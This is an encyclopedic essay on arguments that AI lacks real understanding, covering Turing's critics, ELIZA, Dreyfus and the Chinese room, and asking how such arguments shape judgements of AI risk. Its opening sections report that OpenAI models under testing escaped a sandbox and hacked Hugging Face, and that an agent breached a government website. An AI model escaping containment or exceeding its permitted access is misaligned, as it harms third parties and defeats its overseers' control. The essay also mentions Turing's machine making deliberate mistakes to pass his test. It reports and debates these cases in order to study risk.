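# Arguments that AI lacks real understanding, and their effect on how experts and the public judge AI risk

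## What "understanding" has meant and how it could bear on risk

Since about 1950, critics of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that a machine can produce the right words or moves without understanding them. Well-known forms of the argument include the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room of 1980, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and the "stochastic parrot" of 2021, a metaphor for a program that joins words by probability without reference to meaning. The usual target today is the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions, reason or act. The argument began as philosophy, but people now use it to judge how dangerous AI is, with some concluding that it is more dangerous and others that it is less.

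Both uses appeared within eight days of each other in October 2026. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that in July, OpenAI models under internal testing had escaped a "sandbox", a sealed-off test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. News then broke that an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) had hacked an Australian government health website. In spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), Norman Lewis called that breach serious but the fear around it irrational. Lewis argued that no machine has demonstrated consciousness, understanding, desire or intention, so talk of AI breaking free of human control mistakes a figure of speech for a fact.

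Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, treats AI's lack of understanding as a safety problem. In Seoul, according to Nam (2026) in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he said that LLMs have mastered language, which turned out to be easy, but do not understand the physical world. He argued that any system that acts has to predict the consequences of its actions, and that without this ability nobody can make sure it will act safely. LeCun's company builds systems meant to fill this gap, so he has a stake in the argument. But the same day, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity.

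### Five senses of the word

Lewis and LeCun do not deny the same thing. Lewis's list starts with consciousness, while LeCun is talking about prediction. At least five senses of "understanding" are in circulation:

- Right behaviour. A system understands a story if it answers questions about the story correctly, including new ones. In the false-belief task, which psychologists devised for children, a girl puts a ball in a box and leaves, somebody moves the ball, and the child has to say where the girl will look for it.
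- Grounding, the connection between words and the things outside language that they refer to. Someone who has only read about transparent bags knows what people write about them but has never looked through one.
- Conscious meaning. A person who reads the word "toothache" may remember how a toothache feels. A system without experience has nothing to remember, however well it writes about teeth.
- An inner model of the world, or world model: an internal representation of how things are and change, which a system can use to predict or plan. Such a system could work out what happens to a full cup when somebody pulls the tablecloth, even if no text describes that cup.
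- Lasting learning. A new colleague who hears a client's name corrected once still says it properly next month. An LLM with fixed parameters can use the correction for the rest of the conversation, and then loses it unless some outside memory stores it.

A failure of one kind of understanding is still easily mistaken for a failure of another. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review an example involving models that are now long out of date. In one standard false-belief story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman changed the story by making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, often passed the original test but failed to notice that in the new version the person could see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that such models probably do not grasp other minds. Two years later,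 Pi and colleagues examined the errors and concluded that many came from not inferring that a transparent bag lets people see inside. Many of the errors disappeared once the prompt stated this explicitly. On that reading, the model could represent a belief well enough but lacked knowledge about transparent bags.

### Denial of capability and denial of mind

The distinction between denying a capability and denying a mind applies across all five senses and matters more for risk than the differences among them. A denial of capability is the claim that a system cannot do some task because it does not understand, and it can be refuted by a system that does the task. LeCun made this kind of claim in Seoul when he pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training. A robot that did so would prove him wrong. A denial of mind is the claim that a system lacks meaning, intention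 or consciousness whatever it can do, so no performance can refute it.

The dispute over the Hugging Face break-in shows that someone can deny that AI agents experience anything and still consider them a risk. In late August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely read account that described the agents as a succession of "civilizations" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, replied that the agents do not experience time or anything else, and that they follow their code the way water runs down a slope. Marcus (2026) reprinted the core of the reply with approval in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth did not claim that the agents were weak, and he granted that they had done "unexpectedly bad things" and wanted much better containment.

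But denying that AI has a mind is easily confused with denying that it has a capability. Seth says that agents do not feel emotions, want things or figure things out. Perrigo reported that the agents used a never-before-seen exploit. Their break-in is a counterexample to Seth's claim if "figuring out" means arriving at a solution that nobody supplied, but it is irrelevant if the phrase means consciously puzzling over a problem. A reader who concludes that agents can't figure things out in the ordinary sense has drawn a false belief about capability from an argument about mind.

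### Four routes to a view of risk

"It does not understand" implies nothing about danger by itself. Each use of it needs a further premise, which the speaker usually leaves out.

The simplest inference is that AI is too weak to be dangerous. Newport (2026) applies this to machines too capable for people to control, arguing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build them and that making LLMs bigger will not be nearly enough. The unstated premises are that the danger requires the missing ability and that AI will continue to lack it. These premises are at least arguable for human extinction but look much weaker for smaller disasters. According to 박, LeCun said that current AI does little more than replay existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Software is a large exception, because a system that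 cannot tidy a kitchen may still be able to break into a hospital's computers.

Lewis argues from motive that a system that wants nothing will not turn on anybody. This assumes that harm requires a malicious will, in either the machine or the person using it. The July break-in casts doubt on that assumption, because OpenAI's employees did not direct it and did not know about it for several days. An agent can also work "independently" while following human instructions, though Lewis sees a contradiction there. An instruction can set the goal without specifying the steps, and the trouble in July came from the steps.

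Others deny just as firmly that AI has motives but are more worried, because of the companies that build it. Wright (2026), in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, quotes the economist Christian Catalini as saying that the model did not want to escape and that attention belongs on laboratories whose race for a lead works against security. Marcus went further in October. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, compares the agents to a car with defective brakes, which does not imply that they have motives. LeCun blames the same leaky sandboxes that Seth does, but he has "zero concerns" because he considers such incidents totally preventable, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. So people who agree that the fault lies in the engineering can still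 disagree about the danger. They seem to disagree about whether companies will fix the engineering in time, which has little to do with the nature of understanding.

A third line of argument treats the lack of understanding as the hazard, because people will trust the system anyway. The result is reliance harm, which arises when people trust a system more than its abilities warrant. LeCun's Seoul argument fits here once someone deploys the unpredictable machine he describes. Troy (2026), in *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth*, presents Seth as arguing a related point, that mistaking a product for a person is bad for democracy. These arguments rest on a psychological premise, that people see understanding where there is none and that this impression changes what they do. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, hypothesizes that human brains treat fluent, responsive talk as a sign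 of an agent because, until recently, only living, vulnerable bodies produced it. This would happen even in users who know that the system has no inner life. The hypothesis predicts that how human-like a system seems will depend on the signals it gives off, regardless of what users believe about it. If that is right, telling people that AI does not understand will do little to protect them, so Macrine puts more hope in interface design than in educating users.

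Finally, some people think the question doesn't matter for risk, since the danger depends on what the system does. Patel defended using words like "intention" on these grounds, saying that the agents' behaviour is impossible to make sense of without them. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) claims that treating agents as human-like predicts their behaviour better than treating them as stochastic parrots, and compares this to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which doesn't imply that Amazon has feelings. People also usually focus on behaviour when they describe loss-of-control risk, the risk that capable AI systems act against human interests and cannot be stopped. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, names autonomous agents as the central threat and cites security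 breaches and the manipulation of people.

This position also assumes that past behaviour is a good guide to later behaviour, whatever produces it. Ullman's popcorn example gives a small reason to doubt this. Anyone who passed the original story the way a person does would also have passed the version with the transparent bag, but GPT-3.5 often failed it. Human-like descriptions can therefore predict behaviour well until conditions change, which is when a forecast of danger matters most. It seems fair to set consciousness aside when judging risk, but setting aside the inner model is much harder to justify.

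### The AI effect, and when a definition may fairly change

If critics say "that isn't real understanding" only after a machine has passed the test, people may suspect that no result would satisfy them. The tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it is called the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox", because other fields absorb each success and leave AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people tend to regard a system as just computation once they understand how it works. Michael Haenlein and Andreas Kaplan wrote in 2019 that familiarity also plays a part. For example, machine reading of printed text was once a core problem of AI, but it became ordinary engineering as the products spread.

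None of this shows that the critics are wrong. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, some of them said that it had won by brute-force search, which was broadly true. They may have been changing their standard for understanding after a machine had met it, or people may have just learned that chess requires less understanding than they had thought.

To tell these apart, it helps to ask whether the critic stated the criterion beforehand, whether the system met it, and whether there is evidence, beyond the fact that a machine succeeded, that it used a shortcut.

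Psychologists had settled by 1983 what counts as passing the false-belief task, although they had children in mind. The studies in Keller and Eisenmann's review disagree about whether GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5, passes. Strachan and colleagues found human-level scores, but on published tasks that the model had probably seen in training. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Chen and colleagues built a broader set from scratch and put the model about ten percentage points below people. The worry about training data was reasonable but remained a suspicion, whereas Ullman's altered stories, including one with a transparent bag, produced actual failures. It was therefore fair for a critic in 2023 to say that passing the standard task was not enough for GPT-3.5. But having made the transparent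 bag the criterion, that critic has to accept the result when a later model gets it right, or bring fresh evidence of a shortcut.

The tests apply only to claims that AI lacks a capability. Someone who claims that AI lacks a mind never named a task that would prove them wrong, so they aren't changing their standard if they still hold that view after AI performs well. The problem arises when someone says AI is safe because it cannot do a task and then, once AI does the task, replies that it does not experience doing it. That reply may well be true, but it doesn't support the conclusion that AI is safe, which depended on AI being unable to do the task.

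### What it would take for dismissals to reduce attention

The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* accuses many people who should be paying serious attention to AI of settling for a satisfying scepticism, symbolised by the stochastic parrot, to defend a concept of understanding they never properly examined. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, makes nearly the opposite accusation, that grand words for AI misdirect public concern and derail policy. Both assume that talk about machine minds changes what societies do. The Irish Times column offers no measurements of this effect, which is harder to establish than it sounds because four things have to happen in order.

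1. People hear the argument. This calls for evidence of reach, and for policy it has to be reach among officials. Seth's reply to Patel had 685,000 views when Marcus reprinted it and 1.3 million in the screenshot that Hurley (2026) included in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*. View counts do not show who was persuaded.
2. Hearing it changes what they believe AI can do. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, whom Hurley quotes, thinks that it does: people who see these systems just as tools imagine them as "far more inert, passive, and dumb than they really are". An experiment could check this by giving the argument to a random half of a group and then asking everyone what AI can do. The questions have to concern ability, since a reader might become surer that AI is not conscious and leave every estimate of its skill alone.
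3. The lower estimate of ability lowers risk perception, meaning how likely and how serious people judge a danger to be. Surveys need to ask about dangers separately here, because thinking AI less able could reduce fear of losing control and increase fear of misplaced trust. A month before demanding the recall of AI agents, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. A single score for "worry" would make nonsense of that pair of views.
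4. People who perceive less risk do less about it. The evidence would have to come from votes, budgets, hearings and the like, with some sign that the officials concerned had taken the argument on board and would otherwise have acted.

Even a complete set of correlations would not rule out other explanations. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, dismisses the extinction debate as science fiction in the interview that Cerf (2026) published as *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He cites bad engineering practice at OpenAI and the commercial interests of companies preparing to sell shares. The data would not distinguish a minister who ignored AI risk after listening to Jordan from one who ignored it after listening to Searle. Causation could also run the other way. The Irish Times column says that critics brought existing anxieties about capitalism and power to the subject, which suggests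 that some of them decided how much attention AI deserved before they adopted the argument about understanding. To tell whether the argument changed people's view of the danger, researchers would need to know what they thought of it before they heard the argument.

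## 1950 to 1979: Turing's critics, ELIZA and the first warnings

Most later arguments about whether machines understand go back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing replaced the question "can machines think?" with a game. He reasoned that if the meaning of "think" depends on how people use the word, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

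In the imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper the other player is a man, and most people now describe the game simply as telling a human from a machine. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, but the interrogator can ask about anything. In one sample exchange, the player takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine playing well would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

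Turing admitted that the game is hard on machines, since a machine could think in a way quite unlike a person and fail. He thought this would not matter if some machine did pass, because he meant passing to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. In 1952 he told a BBC radio audience that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine could succeed with no questions barred.

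### The objections of 1950

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that if we can know a machine thinks only by being the machine, then we can know another person thinks only by being that person. Hardly anyone is willing to accept that, and everyone else judges by what people say and do. He imagined an examiner questioning the machine about its sonnet. Asked why it wrote "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Asked about "a winter's day", which would scan, it answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing pointed out that examiners already use such questions to tell whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

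The dilemma leaves out a reasonable position. People have evidence of each other's feelings besides talk, because they share the same kind of body and brain, and someone who feels pain has reason to expect that a similar creature feels it too. A machine that talks well lacks this similarity. Jefferson could therefore have listened to a perfect examination and still denied that the machine felt anything, without changing his standard, since he had asked for felt emotion from the start. That would deny the machine a mind, but Jefferson also contrasted felt emotion with "the chance fall of symbols", as if a machine without feelings could write a sonnet only by luck. A machine that could defend its choice of words would show that this part was wrong.

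The objection named after Ada Lovelace comes from her 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing thought this fairly described the evidence she had but did not settle what other machines could do. He answered the stronger claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise, by saying that machines frequently surprised him. He suggested that people who find this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. In a 1951 BBC lecture, Turing compared writing a program to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination.

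Turing also predicted that a critic would reply that the surprise came from a creative act in the person surprised and reflected no credit on the machine. That reply changes the subject from what the machine does to whether it has a mind. What the machine does matters more to anyone worried about danger, because a machine whose makers cannot foresee its behaviour is a hazard no matter who gets the credit.

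Turing used the name "argument from various disabilities" for objections to machine intelligence of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X include learning from experience, using words properly, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. Some of these objections deny that machines can have an ability, and others depend on what enjoyment is. He thought that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, had little storage and served one narrow purpose. He also noticed that describing a method by which a machine could do X made little impression, because people thought that any mechanical method must be "really rather base". In 1952, before the field of AI had a name, Turing described what is now called the AI effect when he said that one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes "that we don't understand".

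### Continuity and the value of π

The argument from continuity in the nervous system is that a digital computer cannot mimic a nervous system because the computer moves in jumps from one definite state to another. Nerve impulses vary smoothly in size, and a small difference in an incoming impulse can make a large difference to the outgoing one.

Turing answered with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which calculates with smoothly varying physical quantities. Some of these machines typed out their answers. Suppose an interrogator asks one for the value of π, which is about 3.1416. The answer will be slightly off, and a digital computer cannot predict exactly what it will be. But it can give the right sort of answer by choosing at random among nearby values:

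| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The average of these answers is 3.1406, and they typically differ from it by a little under 0.01. If the analyser's own answers vary in about the same way, an interrogator who sees only typed numbers will find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. The interrogator would immediately identify a computer that typed 3.14159265 every time. To pass, the computer has to match the range of the analyser's answers and how often each one occurs, closely enough that the interrogator can't detect a difference, but it doesn't have to reproduce any particular sequence of them. By the same reasoning, a machine imitating Jefferson would need to produce a sentence he might well have said, but would not need to predict his next one.

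The reply has a practical gap, because somebody has to find the right probabilities, which is easy for π and very hard for a conversation. It also addresses only the machine's output, so it does not answer anyone who thinks continuous activity is itself part of having a mind. Most continuity objections people raise today are about lasting memory or a persisting self, which smooth signals would not supply.

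### Warnings that did not wait for an answer

In the 1950 paper, Turing discussed what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He thought that few people said this openly but that it affected most who considered the matter. If he was right, some people deny that machines can think because the idea frightens them, rather than losing their fear because they heard a good argument against machine thought.

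Turing's own view of the danger did not depend on settling what thinking is. In a lecture from around 1951, he assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible, and said that they would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. He added that "at some stage" people should expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. On the BBC in May 1951, he said that speakers on this subject usually offered a grain of comfort by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, but that he could offer none.

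Some scholars think Turing was joking. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, calls his response to the alarm "gentle mockery" and points to his remark that the pig or the rat might supersede humanity too. An article published by Oxford University Press (2018) finds satire of both the utopian and the dystopian views. *Irony with a Point*, a study of the same lectures, interprets the passage about control as a comment on people's emotional response, especially that of intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. Turing was being ironic, but he was still making a claim about the danger. Right after mentioning the pig and the rat, he said the new danger was much closer, almost certain to arrive within a millennium if it came at all, and "certainly something which can give us anxiety". He didn't call for action, though. The only remedy he proposed was turning off the power at strategic moments,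 and even then, he said, people would feel greatly humbled.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made a serious accusation that is central to this dispute. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that the public assumed machines cannot be original, inferred that they must always remain subject to their makers, and that, on this basis, "many people have pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques". He gave no figures and named nobody, so this is his impression of public opinion at the time. But the inference he identified is faulty, because even if a machine produces only what people put into it, they may not be able to follow what it does or stop it in time.

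Wiener's evidence was a program for playing checkers (draughts) that adjusted the weights it gave to features of the board based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener also warned that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism comes too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making unsaleable bottles, and a machine trained on war games that wins on points even though the nation does not survive. Although neither machine wants anything, both are dangerous because they pursue exactly the goal they were given, so people need to be sure that it is the goal they really desire.

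I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument its best-known form. He had described the idea as early as 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was more hopeful than this proviso suggests, since his first sentence says that human survival depends on building the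 machine early. He also thought it would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but it was not.

Unlike Turing, Good thought that behaviour was not enough to explain meaning. He proposed that a statement S means, to a given person or machine, the difference it makes to what they think of next. As a first approximation, he took each possible next thought A and measured

log [ P(A after hearing S) / P(A after hearing that S is false) ]

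with earlier thoughts and frame of mind held fixed. If hearing that a bridge is down makes the thought of another road eight times as likely as hearing that it isn't, that ratio is part of what the sentence means. He expected machines to acquire meaning because it saves storage. If every proposition can be worded in a hundred ways, linking two propositions by their wordings takes 10,000 links, and linking them by their meaning takes one. An artificial neural network could learn this much as a child does, through rewards and corrections. So the clearest early argument for losing control came from someone who expected machines to understand, in a sense that has to do with their inner workings and leaves consciousness aside.

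### ELIZA and the danger of misplaced trust

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described ELIZA, the next machine to unsettle people. ELIZA understood nothing in any of these senses. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions.

The program looked for keywords in what the user typed and picked the highest-ranked one. Each keyword came with patterns for taking a sentence apart and templates for building a reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program could apply the pattern "anything, *you*, anything, *me*" to isolate the word "hate", then use the template "What makes you think I … you?" to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" The pattern accepts any words in the gap, so "It seems that you glorp me" would get an equally fluent reply. If the program found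 no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark it had stored.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, so she must have known that she was typing to a program. After a few exchanges with it, she still asked him to leave the room, which fits Macrine's hypothesis about fluent talk. Some psychiatrists thought that such programs might grow into automatic therapy, with one computer treating several hundred patients an hour. These are anecdotes, and nobody measured how many users reacted like the secretary or what they believed.

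In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that this lack of understanding was dangerous. He thought that judging or treating a person draws on having lived a human life, with a body, a childhood and other people to lose. A computer has no such history, so he considered any intelligence it has alien to human concerns. He expected people to hand such decisions to computers anyway, partly because they overrate computers and partly because they have come to think of judgement as calculation. He reported that John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, had asked what judges know that nobody can tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene.

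Weizenbaum conflated two arguments. The first concerns capability: nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. The second is that computers ought not to do certain things, however well they can do them. This is harder to defend when lives depend on the outcome. If a program reached fairer verdicts than judges do, a defendant might reasonably prefer it, even if it lacked human experience. The first argument doesn't depend on the second, and it was a good reason for caution about ELIZA.

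### Dreyfus, Hofstadter and chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the programs of symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by applying explicit rules to symbols, which dominated the field at the time. He made his argument in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In one of his examples, taken from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a child looking for a toy box finds it "in the pen", and readers know at once that this is a playpen. A programmer can add facts about the sizes of boxes and pens, but the program then needs rules for deciding which facts matter, and further rules for applying those rules. Dreyfus concluded that people don't rely on such rules, and that they see what is relevant because they have bodies and purposes and are already involved in a situation.

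Dreyfus's diagnosis of symbolic AI has held up well. Today's language models mostly learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and they handle the pen example easily. But Dreyfus also made the testable claim that digital computers in general could not do tasks such as translating ordinary language, and this claim turned out to be false.

Dreyfus was more careful about chess than his opponents remembered. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had forecast a computer world champion within ten years. Dreyfus replied in 1965 that no program played even amateur chess, although Wiener had credited them with a respectable amateur game five years before. He argued that a strong player uses a sense of the whole position to find the part of the board that matters, and only then works through possible moves. A program without this sense has to work through every possibility,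 and the possibilities multiply too fast. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus, to the delight of AI researchers. He protested that he had described the programs of 1965 and had never said what later ones could not do, and his wording supports him. But his explanation did suggest that faster search would not get programs very far, and they improved mostly by searching faster. The program Belle became a master in the United States in 1983, within the 10 to 25 years that Wiener's friends had predicted.

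In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He wrote that programs might one day beat everyone at chess, but they would have general intelligence, and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. He labelled this a speculation, but it ruled out a champion that could only play chess. That made it riskier than Jefferson's demand for felt emotion or Weizenbaum's moral objection, neither of which ruled out anything a machine might do. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* also contains one of the best-known statements of the AI effect.

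Deep Blue was the kind of program Hofstadter had ruled out, one that could beat the chess champion but could not discuss poetry or anything else. It examined around 200 million positions a second and won its 1997 match against the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in February 1996, when an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't, and that one could bypass deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping wings.

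So the definition did change after a machine had met it. That counts against Hofstadter, who had stated his criterion beforehand. In his favour, he said openly that he had been wrong, and there was independent evidence that Deep Blue played chess differently from people, because its engineers had built it to search on a scale that no person could. Dreyfus had less to revise, because his 1972 book had already classed chess as a formal game, separate from the open-ended situations where he thought computers would fail. He could therefore call chess a special case without inventing the distinction afterwards.

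In 1965 Good proposed a check for one kind of shortcut. A program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called a hollow victory, so he suggested shuffling the back-row pieces to defeat "mere parrot learning". Chess programs are now far stronger than people at shuffled chess too. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions. That is hard to dismiss as brute force, although AlphaZero, like Deep Blue, could not talk about poetry.

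It was reasonable to reclassify chess as a task that doesn't require general intelligence, but doing so ought to have weakened a common inference about other tasks. Before 1997 someone could argue that a machine champion was a long way off because chess requires general intelligence and machines lack it. Machines did lack it, but the conclusion was wrong because chess doesn't require it. Anyone making the same argument about hacking or persuasion needs evidence that the task requires what machines lack, and showing that people use understanding to do it is not enough. Hofstadter became much more worried about AI in 2023.

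## 1980 to 2015: the Chinese room and the case against fearing superintelligence

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) supposed that a program could answer questions as well as a native speaker, and argued that a computer running it would still understand nothing. This argument, known as the Chinese room, does not forecast what programs will never be able to do. Deep Blue could prove Hofstadter wrong because he had made such a forecast about chess programs.

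Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale University to answer questions about stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who hear this say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves that out. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored a "script", a description of what usually happens in a restaurant. Some AI researchers concluded that the computer literally understood the story, and that the program explained how people understand stories. Searle called this view "strong AI". He didn't object to "weak AI", the use of computers to test theories about the mind.

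To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself.

1. Searle, who reads no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. They pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules because they pick out the symbols only by shape.
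3. They pass him a third batch, with further rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
4. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules a program. Searle knows none of this.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

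The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands the English and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program can't be what makes someone understand. Critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees, and he agreed, since he understood French better than German. But he understood no Chinese at all, and he thought the same was true of the computer.

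### From symbols to meaning

Searle's explanation was that a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (what the symbols stand for). What the computer lacks, in his terms, is intentionality, the property of being about something. In 1984 he put this as an argument with three premises, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*:

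1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

The room is meant to support the third premise. Several critics have accepted that premise but disputed the conclusion. They argue that a program does nothing until a computer runs it, and that computer is a physical machine whose parts act on each other and on the world. The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so nobody can make a cake by following a recipe.

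Searle's prepared defence was that the same program could run on water pipes, or on a computer Weizenbaum had described, made of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. He found it incredible that such things would understand Chinese, but many of his critics find it believable, provided the stones move in the right pattern. Neither side can use the premises to persuade the other.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines. He thought that something made of other materials might understand too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He argued that a simulation lacks those powers, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. The comparison is weaker when the product is information, because a program that simulates an accountant produces accounts that a company can file.

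### Four replies

Before publishing the argument, Searle presented it to several groups of AI researchers, and he labelled their replies by where he had heard them. The systems reply, from Berkeley, is that Searle is only part of the room, like a processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". He added that his stomach could also be described as processing information, though nobody thinks it understands anything.

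The philosopher David Cole, among others, replied that there might then be two minds in one head. If somebody asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers come from the program and its data and don't describe Searle. So Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't prove that nobody understands it. This is a good objection to Searle's inference, but it isn't evidence that a second mind exists. The only sign of one is the good answers, and the two sides disagree about whether those are enough.

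Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle said the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and he could move the robot's limbs by following rules, without knowing there was a robot. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped develop the theory that minds are computational, thought this proved only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong link between the symbols and the world, and that some other link might work. Many philosophers are now sympathetic to a version of this "robot reply", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But its supporters have conceded part of Searle's case, because they make understanding depend on something besides the program.

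The brain-simulator reply concerns a program that copies the brain of a Chinese speaker, nerve firing by nerve firing. Searle replaced the symbols with water pipes, one connection for each junction between nerve cells, and had the man in the room open and shut valves according to the rules. He thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. Here he was relying on his readers' sense that plumbing can't understand anything, whereas earlier he had reported what he would notice from inside the room.

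In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that this kind of intuition is unreliable. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but it would be a mistake to conclude that light is not an electromagnetic wave. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, posed a harder problem for Searle. He imagined chips gradually replacing a person's brain cells, each doing exactly what the old cell did. The person would keep talking as before but, if Searle is right, would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle can accept this without contradiction, but he must then say that someone could lose all understanding of language without anybody, perhaps including that person, being able to tell.

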